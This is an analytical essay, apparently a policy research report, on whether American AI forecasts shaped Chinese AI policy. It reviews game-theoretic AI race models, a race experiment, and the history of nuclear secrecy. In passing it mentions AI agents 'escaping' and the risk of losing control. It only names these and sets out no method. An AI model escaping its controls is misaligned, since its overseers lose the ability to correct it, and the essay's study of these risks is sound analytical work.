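"Intelligence explosion" is the only real candidate for a borrowed phrase, and it is a weak one. The phrase is much older than the forecasts. Yu's summary of Aschenbrenner used *zhineng baozha*, literally an explosion, while Qing Yuan wrote *zhineng baofa*, which some Chinese readers take more loosely as a burst of intelligence. A writer copying from a Chinese summary of *Situational Awareness* would more likely have used its wording. Similar phrases can also come from a common source. "Mutually assured disruption", in the headline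 about Zhou Hongyi, resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but both play on the Cold War's "mutually assured destruction".

Timing is the weakest kind of evidence because so many American texts were published. About half the days between June 2024 and November 2026 fell within three months after one came out, so a Chinese document released on a random day had about an even chance of appearing to follow a forecast.

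| Chinese statement | Latest American text before it | Explanation that needs no forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First safety framework, September 2024 | *Situational Awareness*, 3 months | China's governance initiative of 2023 |
| AI+ plan, August 2025 | *AI 2027*, nearly 5 months | Announced in 2024; DeepSeek |
| Second safety framework, September 2025 | *AI 2027*, 5 months | Chinese scientists; yearly update |
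| Five-Year Plan proposals, October 2025 | *AI 2027*, over 6 months | Fixed cycle; chip controls |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | *AI 2040*, same month | Official warnings since 2023 |
| Chen's essay, 13 September 2026 | Amodei's essay, 1 day | Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Third safety framework, 14 September 2026 | Amodei's essay, 2 days | Agents and their escapes; yearly update |
| *Qiushi* essay, 16 November 2026 | Amodei's essay, 2 months | Escapes; Xi's speech |
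| "Joint guardrails", 20 November 2026 | Amodei's essay, 2 months | Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden |

The shortest gaps between a Western forecast and a Chinese policy are the weakest evidence of influence. A long safety framework can't be written and cleared in two days, and TC260 publishes one every September. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests one reason for the yearly updates is that they help the Cyberspace Administration keep its influence over AI policy. Chinese newspapers can react much faster, but their coverage doesn't show that policy changed. On 10 September the Global Times relayed a warning by three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, two days after Axios had reported it (Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* has a translation).

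Timing would be evidence of influence only if Beijing changed course soon after a forecast appeared and no new model, incident, sanction or upcoming deadline could explain the change. None of the nine statements meets that standard. The forecasts may still have contributed, since a change can have several causes, but the explanations in the last column leave little for the forecasts to explain.

The record does support one foreign influence. Around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough, 16 companies in China announced safety commitments that Singer and Sheehan found substantially similar to those that companies from around the world had made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The resemblance is specific, and the Chinese commitments came later. Unlike a story about a fictional company, the diplomatic meeting in Seoul produced an agreed text that Chinese companies could adopt.

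### Did China "wake up" in mid-2026?

*AI 2027* made a prediction about Chinese policy for mid-2026, a date that has now arrived. In the scenario, China's leader, who had avoided a big push on AI, commits to one. Nationalisation starts with companies sharing their findings, the best researchers gradually merge into a collective led by DeepCent, and most new AI chips go to the Tianwan data centre.

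In the summer of 2026, the visible Chinese industry looked nothing like one in which a single collective had absorbed the best researchers and most of the new chips. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, DeepSeek released the final version of V4 Pro in August, and Zhipu also had a strong model, GLM-5.3. All three companies published their weights, according to Zhou Li (2026) in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*. Such a collective would hardly have left three rivals able to build these models, or let them publish the weights. By October, China had nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Zhou Li thought the United States was the country tightening state control, and pointed to Bessent's talks with leading AI companies about placing roughly 5% of their shares in a vehicle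 chosen by the government.

The scenario was arguably right in part. Beijing tightened its hold on DeepSeek, though that began by mid-2025 and stopped far short of nationalisation. Xi gave a major speech on AI in July 2026, and Chen wrote in September of using the state's ability to mobilise resources across the whole country. But China's leadership had been paying close attention to AI since 2017, so it was already alert to the technology's importance, and Chen tied mobilisation to an "application-oriented approach". A secret project could exist alongside the public companies, but it would have to be much smaller than the one in the scenario, or its use of chips and researchers would be noticeable.

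The missed prediction is also evidence about whether the scenario influenced Beijing. If publishing it had given Beijing the idea of centralising AI research, the effect should have started to show in mid-2026. Perhaps Chinese officials read it and decided that centralising was a mistake, but there is no evidence for that either. The simpler conclusion is that Beijing continued its existing policy.

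### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

People who think so have more evidence in 2026 than they had before. Chen called AI the main arena of technological competition and a new arena for rivalry between major powers. In the third framework, TC260 called promoting innovation its first priority but also gave development and safety equal weight. Chinese company leaders talk openly about recursive self-improvement. Jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improvement "a very plain idea". The companies have also caught up enough for a race to make sense. In July, Kimi K3 ranked fourth among 189 models tested by Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

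Others doubt that China is racing to build AGI first, and they point to where the state directs its effort. AI+ aims to get AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, which a country can do well without being first to AGI. The open weights are also evidence against such a race, because a government that expected one model to give its owner lasting dominance would not let companies put the weights online for Americans to download. Jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect AGI but don't take superintelligence as seriously. If so, they might compete hard for customers without thinking that the winner takes everything.

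Neither argument is conclusive. Open weights are also a good strategy for whoever is behind, since they attract users and help spread Chinese technology abroad, and a company can stop publishing once it is ahead. A state that only wants useful applications still needs strong models to build them on. Beijing also has good reasons to hide a race, so official documents about smart homes can't prove that it isn't in one.

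Part of the disagreement comes from treating China as a single actor. Zhipu and Moonshot may be racing while the State Council has other priorities, much as OpenAI and Anthropic raced for years without an order from Washington. Another part comes from the word "race", which can mean competing hard or giving up caution to arrive first. Beijing is racing in the first sense. The closest documented case of the second is from 2023, when the government relaxed its draft rules so that companies could catch up with ChatGPT, and most of what it relaxed concerned control of information. In 2026 it was adding rules. Guidelines from May require developers to be able to detect and block improper behaviour by agents, and in August a Foreign Ministry official said that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. The safety frameworks are only guidance, so Beijing gives up little by issuing them,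 but a government that had decided to drop caution would have no reason to keep expanding them.

The public evidence therefore fits better with a government that wants to stay competitive and use AI widely than with one that is racing for superintelligence. That could change quickly, perhaps through alarm like Zhou Hongyi's about Mythos. The first signs would probably be practical, such as officials telling a leading Chinese company to stop publishing its model weights, or ordering that the country's best chips be pooled for one training run.

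## What do models and experiments say about informing a rival in a race?

A government that is not yet racing for superintelligence might start after learning something new about its rival or the technology. It is hard to tell from the diplomatic record which news would have that effect, because too many things change at once. In a formal model, a researcher can change one belief and hold everything else fixed. Most existing models are built to test whether a race is safer when each side knows how capable the other is. A scenario forecast contains little news about that, but the same equations also show what happens when beliefs about the prize, the danger or the rival's plans change.

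### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level, *s*. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

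A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. The leader is ahead by *D* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *D* to the laggard, since that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard therefore overtakes if

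*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without letting the laggard overtake, so it chooses a safety level of *s* = *D*/*e*, its lead divided by the hostility between the teams, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.8 reduces that chance to 20%. If the teams are less hostile, with *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The leader wins in all three cases, so the danger comes from the safety it gives up to stay ahead of the laggard.

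Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with one where each team knows only its own capability and another where no team knows even its own. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams. A high *μ* means that capability matters much more than cutting corners.

| What the teams know | Bitter rivals, capability matters a lot (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | Milder rivals, capability matters little (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) |
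|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their positions. Each team then has to choose one level of safety for every situation it might be in. Cutting corners slightly would rarely decide the race, but it would make the AI more dangerous every time the team won. A team that knows its position can limit its corner-cutting to situations where it helps.

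The second and third rows are harder to compare. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when the other team is weak too. If both capabilities are public, the winner takes big risks whenever the other team is close behind, whether both teams are strong or both are weak. When capability matters a lot, close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so making capabilities public is worse. When the teams are not very hostile, a narrow lead is less dangerous, and making capabilities public can be better. The paper's advice is therefore to encourage teams to share what they know when they are not very hostile and capability matters little, and otherwise to encourage secrecy, although secrecy can make it harder for the teams to trust each other.

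Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to the position of a team that doesn't know its own capability. Researchers knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. *Situational Awareness* tried to remove this ignorance by arguing that more computing power and better algorithms would be enough. In the model, a text that moves everyone from the first row to the second does harm. Such a text would have done far more harm in 2013 than in 2024, because by 2024 ChatGPT had shown every government which approach was working.

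### When the stronger side can lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model but allowed for luck. If one of two states has the higher score by some margin, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × margin)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A margin of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 77% of the time at *m* = 6, and practically always at *m* = 50. The older model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

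Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, because the laggard sees that cutting corners won't save it and the leader has room to be careful, but they cut safety sharply when they discover they are close. The second effect is weak in an indecisive race, since a small gain in speed hardly changes who wins and isn't worth the risk of a disaster. At the fairly high enmity the paper plots (0.9), keeping capabilities secret is more dangerous than revealing them when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6, and less dangerous when it is above 6. Secrecy does harm here when a state wrongly thinks it is behind, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

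In a plain-language summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager consider two of the older model's assumptions unrealistic. The first is that the team with the higher score always wins, and this assumption is why the two papers disagree about disclosure. The second is that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests can cause one too, each state benefits less from its own caution and takes less care, so the race becomes more dangerous whatever the states know.

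The summary also states that there is "no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive". This is too strong, because Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a race between states that know nothing is always at least as safe as one in which each knows its own capability. The claim is correct only about telling a state its rival's capability when it already knows its own, a situation that describes the United States and China reasonably well.

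Whether disclosure would make their race safer therefore depends mostly on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected early research to be indecisive, and they were writing when many experts still thought human-level AI was decades away. An intelligence explosion would make the race about as decisive as possible, because a lead of a few months could grow into an enormous one. The older, more pessimistic model fits the final stage of the race better if Kokotajlo and his colleagues are right about how AI will develop, while the newer model fits better if progress depends on many separate discoveries that either side might make first.

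### People playing the race

Real people may not behave like the teams in these models. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people to play an online game. Their main analysis covers 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, with each player running a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race.

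The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, far more than the 2.4 units a player could earn in a single round. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Players facing the 90% maximum were about as careful as those facing 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be more careful (Cohen's *d* of −0.03, where *d* measures a difference in standard deviations and 0.2 counts as small). Both groups were somewhat more careful than the group facing 10% (*d* of 0.32 and 0.34). The players' general attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

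The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the same estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han ran all of these comparisons after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

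The experiment also didn't test disclosure. Every player could always see the opponent's last move, progress and accumulated risk, so there was no uninformed group for comparison. And the danger fell only on the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. The experiment does suggest that people cut corners on safety when they see a rival doing so. *AI 2027* contains this kind of news about a rival, since both countries in its story neglect safety.

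### When a pause is in a state's interest

In both race models so far, a disaster is never worse than a total defeat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) to find out when self-interest would lead states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe victory is worth 1, a catastrophe costs *C*, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A pausing state is slower but completely safe, and it can still win, so "pause" here means careful development rather than a halt.

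For two equally capable states, pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses if

*C* ≥ ½ × (*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/*σ*)) − 1,

where *σ* is the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build. Pausing is the better reply even to a rival that races if

*C* ≥ ½ × (0.85*W*/0.15) × (exp(0.15/*σ*) − 1) − 1.

With a winner-takes-all prize (*W* = 1) and little uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1), the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6 both states race, and above 8.9 both pause. In between, each state wants to do whatever the other does. At *C* = 4, for example, a state's expected payoffs are as follows.

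| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| Race | 0.20 | −0.18 |

Both states do best if both pause, but a state that is sure its rival will race should race too. A state that isn't sure should pause if it thinks the chance of the rival racing is below 69%. At *C* = 2 a joint pause is still possible, but each state will pause only if it thinks that chance is below 21%. Greater danger therefore makes states willing to pause even when they think the rival is more likely to race.

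Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this kind of situation a trust dilemma, in which each side races only because it fears that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by racing even if it knows that the other won't. They argue that the usual reasons for racing lead to a trust dilemma, because if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race is likely to cause a great-power war or a loss of control, and also threatens liberal democracy.

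Getting both states to pause is harder when one is ahead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, if one state leads by 0.2, the leader pauses and the laggard races when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader has little reason to take risks because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake a cautious rival. News of danger could therefore persuade the leading country to slow down without persuading the one behind it.

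Roussel and colleagues believe the perceived cost of losing control is rising, so a moratorium may be closer than most people assume. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the creation of AI safety institutes. These are reasonable evidence of what researchers and the public think, but in the model, heads of government make the choice. President Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that he gives more weight to *W* than to *C*.

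A model from the research organisation RAND gives a similar result. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, conclude that countries will speed up when the benefits of being first outweigh the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, countries may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. They expect the incentives to keep favouring speed until countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. Common knowledge means that each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Two secret intelligence assessments cannot create it, even if they agree. A published forecast that everyone has read can help, but only if each government believes that the other took it seriously.

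### Danger that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a worse shared disaster doesn't reduce the incentive to deploy first. Suppose that deploying AGI first is worth 100, that coming second is worth nothing, and that whoever deploys it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs each side 1,000. The expected value is 100 − 200 = −100 for going first and 0 − 200 = −200 for coming second, so going first is better by 100. If the disaster costs 5,000 instead, the values are −900 and −1,000, and the difference is still 100.

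The size of the disaster cancels out of the comparison because each side suffers it whoever is to blame. Tan's "suicide region" is the set of conditions in which states deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off, and Tan shows that this region grows as the disaster gets worse. More frightening forecasts would not help, and even a real accident, short of total ruin, would not stop the race.

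The cancellation works only if the disaster is equally likely whichever side goes first. If holding back reduced the chance from 20% to 10%, perhaps because the rival would then feel able to take more care, coming second would be worth −100 in the first example, the same as going first. Holding back would then be the better choice if the disaster meant a loss of more than 1,000. The two papers that favour restraint both assume that a state's own caution makes the world safer, whereas in Tan's model it doesn't.

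Tan attributes the difference from the RAND model to timing. The RAND researchers modelled countries that have not yet decided whether to race, while Tan modelled a race in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. If Beijing is still mainly trying to spread AI through its economy, as its public policies suggest, then news of danger could still influence it. The same news might have no effect on a government that already believes its rival will build superintelligence regardless.

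### Rivals who cannot see each other stop

Two sides that both want to stop may still fail to. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good, and notes that the model may also apply to countries. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced company and disappears once both have stopped. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue.

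If the rival notices the stop only after a delay, the company that stopped first falls behind in the meantime and is still exposed to the danger. When the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain, even though both would rather stop together. With shorter delays, both stop, but a little later than they would have with perfect information.

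Faster detection can also do harm if each company suspects that its rival would never stop. In one of the paper's examples, each company sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If it takes three periods on average to notice that a rival has stopped, the companies may both stop or may race forever. If it takes one period, they always race forever. At half a period, both outcomes are possible again. With faster detection, a company loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, but if both wait, neither stops. When detection is faster still, a company may be willing to stop first because it can expect a willing rival to follow almost at once. The numbers depend on the values chosen for the model, but the example shows that a small increase in transparency can be worse than no increase.

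A second paper from September 2026, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models companies that can slow down and speed up again, as Amodei had proposed that month. In the model, pacing is easier to sustain when the hazard is higher, when safety research advances faster and when companies care more about the future. It is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities before release, because a company that stops pacing itself can build a large lead before its rival reacts.

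This supports Kokotajlo's call for AI companies to be open about nearly everything they do. It also shows the limits of a forecast, because *AI 2040* can describe a slowdown that both sides verify, but Beijing can't learn from it whether an American laboratory has slowed down.

### What a scenario forecast would change

The papers on disclosure deal with how capable a rival is now, and *Racing to Ruin* deals with whether a rival has stopped. The American forecasts told Beijing little about either question that its own experts could not have worked out. The forecasts are more likely to change a government's beliefs about the size of the prize, the danger, the timing and its rival's intentions. None of the papers tests how a government reacts to reading a forecast, but most of these beliefs correspond to something in the models.

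News of a bigger prize makes a race more likely or more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high because losing would badly damage a state's security, even if the two sides have no old quarrel. A forecast that persuades Beijing that the winner will be able to dominate the loser therefore raises enmity, *e*. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.2, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 increased the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. A bigger prize may also attract new competitors. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with public capabilities and *e* and *μ* both equal to 1, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75%.

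News of greater danger usually favours restraint, though less reliably. It has no effect in Tan's model, and when states are unequal it may restrain only the leader. The players in the experiment reacted to the difference between 10% and 60% but not between 60% and 90%, so a warning may have little effect on officials who are already worried. The effect also depends on the kind of danger. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a risk that remains after everyone has stopped. A higher level of this risk prolongs the race, because companies that may be ruined anyway have less to protect. Only the prospect of the risk growing gives them a reason to stop. A forecast therefore gives a government a reason to hold back if it describes the next step as the dangerous one, but may not if it describes everyone as already at risk of catastrophe.

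An earlier forecast date mostly encourages racing. Suppose a programme costs 30 and is sure to win a prize worth 100. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the prize is worth 86 today if it is three years away, but only 23, less than the programme costs, if it is 30 years away. An earlier date also brings the danger closer, but this can deter a government only if it thinks holding back would reduce the danger.

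Forecasts that give a wide range of dates are safer as well as more honest, because confident dates can make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that states which expect rapid progress are likely to see the race as decisive, and that a more decisive race is usually more dangerous. They warned that unfounded hype about "rapid, certain progress" could raise the risk needlessly. Much of the rapid progress has happened since 2023, which weakens the warning, but nobody's dates are certain. Certainty also makes a joint pause harder to sustain in the moratorium model, where halving *σ* from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the danger needed for a stable pause from about 0.8 to 1.6.

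A near date could also have the opposite effect on a country that is far behind, because it might see no point in trying to catch up. This probably doesn't apply to China, which by Kokotajlo's estimate is only months behind.

News about a rival's intentions may matter most, and it can influence even officials who believe nothing else in the forecast. Suppose Beijing faces the payoffs in the table and should pause as long as it puts the chance of an American race below 69%. If its estimate is 50%, it pauses. If *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* then convince it that influential Americans are determined to win, and its estimate rises to 80%, it races, even though the prize and the danger haven't changed. Critics fear that forecasts could become self-fulfilling in this way. A credible plan for a joint slowdown would lower the estimate, but because the plan is nonbinding, it would probably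 do so less than an American policy would.

A single scenario may change several of these beliefs at once. In the moratorium model with equal states and *σ* = 0.1, a joint pause would become impossible if *AI 2027* raised a reader's estimate of the winner's advantage from 0.7 to 1 but left the estimated harm from catastrophe at 1.2. If the scenario also raised the estimated harm to 2, the two changes would nearly offset each other. A joint pause would be possible again, but each state would accept only a 21% chance of the other racing, compared with 27% before it read the scenario.

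However, few readers take in both messages equally. The popular Chinese versions of the forecasts mostly left out the rivalry, and in these models that omission should favour restraint.

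## What did silence and publication do in the early nuclear race?

The race models assume that governments react predictably to news about a rival. The early nuclear race offers a partial check on this assumption, because historians can now read many of the secret papers and see what governments knew when they made decisions. Western scientists and officials tried both silence and publication, and Moscow often noticed which one they chose.

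### Szilard's campaign

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began to wonder whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. A neutron would break up an atomic nucleus, releasing more neutrons that would break up further nuclei. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought the plan unworkable and suspected that he wanted to make money from his patent.

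In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that neutrons could split uranium. Nobody yet knew whether the splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. When Szilard asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep the research secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the remote possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions.

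On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who led the only other group about to do the crucial experiment, a test of whether fission releases neutrons. He mostly explained a cable that might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea of secrecy, and in March they published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

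The Columbia group had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to delay publishing them. Szilard and his friends won over two prominent British physicists, a laboratory in Washington, the journal's editor and, despite his doubts, Niels Bohr, but they still needed the French to agree.

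Joliot's team disliked secrecy on principle. They feared losing funding if someone else published first, and they doubted that papers passed around four countries would stay out of Germany. The proposal also seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and an American news service had wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had announced the French result. The US government's history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, blames a different lapse, a letter published in the *Physical Review* because its authors had submitted it before all the Americans joined the agreement. On either account, Joliot thought the secret was already getting out.

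He refused, and on 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists independently wrote to the War Office. The timing of these letters is hard to explain without a common cause, and it is better evidence of influence than anything known about how AI forecasts have affected the Chinese government.

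Weart credits Joliot's paper with starting official research into nuclear energy in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. MIRI's *New report* (2015) goes further and says that the paper caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. That claim is too strong, because Britain did not decide to build a bomb until 1941 and Germany never did. Newspapers and radio were also already discussing the prospect of a bomb in 1939, as *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes. If Joliot had agreed to wait, the letters to the German ministries would probably have come later, but nobody can say how much later.

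### What the silence hid

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in neutral America continued to publish, and Szilard kept trying to stop them. He withheld his own February 1940 paper, which concluded that a nuclear reactor could probably be made to work.

Szilard's most important success was keeping a measurement of carbon unpublished. The reactor physicists had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard. Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a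 rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

The silence left the German mistake uncorrected, though it didn't cause the mistake. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI judges that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average across the ways events might have gone, but may have had little actual effect because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. One possible reason is lack of interest. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Werner Heisenberg named a very small sum when the German armaments minister asked him in 1942 what he needed for a bomb.

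Some useful papers were still published. In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee working in Birmingham, published a method for calculating critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. He later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. In 1940 he and Otto Frisch used the method in a secret memorandum showing that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium, not tons. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, also used Peierls's paper and estimated 10 kilograms.

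In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium. Szilard persuaded Turner to hold the paper back, but on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a paper by two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of Turner's process without seeing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors and set up a committee to vet papers on fission. Within a few weeks, without government help, the committee had imposed complete censorship on American fission research. Authors were to get credit later, when their papers would carry the original dates. In April 1946 the army wrote to the *Physical Review* asking for the release of withheld research that no longer endangered national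 security (APS News, 2024).

### The silence that Flerov noticed

In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. In 1942, while serving in the army, he looked through foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's profile of Flerov, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. JF Ptak Science Books quotes another version, in which American silence about Flerov's own discovery helped reveal the project.

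How much a silence reveals depends on how likely it would be without a secret project. Suppose Flerov had put the chance of an American bomb project at 20%, and thought that a project would silence the journals 90% of the time. If ordinary wartime disruption would have silenced them 30% of the time, the missing papers should have raised his estimate to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%.

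If disruption would have silenced them only 5% of the time, his estimate should have risen to 82%. The American silence was therefore more revealing than the British one. Britain had been withholding anything remotely military since 1939, whereas the American papers stopped while the United States was still at peace.

Flerov wrote to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, and then to Stalin. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. His inference was correct, but there is only thin evidence that American secrecy started the Soviet bomb project. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter. Dyakov's (2013) history of the Ioffe Institute, where Flerov worked, says that the fate of the original letters is unknown, but that one of them reached Sergei Kaftanov, who oversaw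 science for the wartime leadership. Flerov was back at the institute by August 1942, but its director had asked for him, so the letter may not have been the reason.

By then Moscow had much better information. By October 1941 Soviet intelligence had a report by Britain's MAUD committee, which had concluded that a bomb could be made with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and would take a few years to build. The source was almost certainly the spy John Cairncross, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. At first nobody in Moscow acted on the report. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that such good information was a trap. Holloway said that Stalin ordered a project only after receiving further intelligence about German work. The decree, the State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization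 of Work on Uranium* (28 September 1942), required the Academy of Sciences to report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible.

Most historians give espionage more credit than the letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's new interest to intelligence reports. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a scholarly review of Holloway's book, says that Beria first drew Stalin's attention to the British and American plans in early 1942. The New York Review of Books left open whether the letter alone would have made a difference. The letter could have made the spies' reports more believable, since it is easier to suspect that a document is forged than that every American physics journal is part of a conspiracy, but there is no evidence that Beria reasoned this way.

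Open publication had already failed to persuade the Soviet leadership to start a bomb project. In February 1941, the *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* urged military work on uranium, based on recent research, most of it published abroad. Senior Soviet scientists thought the idea impractical, and the leadership rejected it, as the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Conclusion on Proposal of Maslov and Spinel* records. Moscow started a bomb project later, after learning that its rivals were working in secret.

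Even then the project was small. Dyakov dates the real start of work to spring 1943, and in May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were asking for another 400 people for the main laboratory.

### The Smyth Report

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 changed that. Two weeks later Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb a crash programme, and by 1951 over 600,000 people were working on it, many of them mining uranium.

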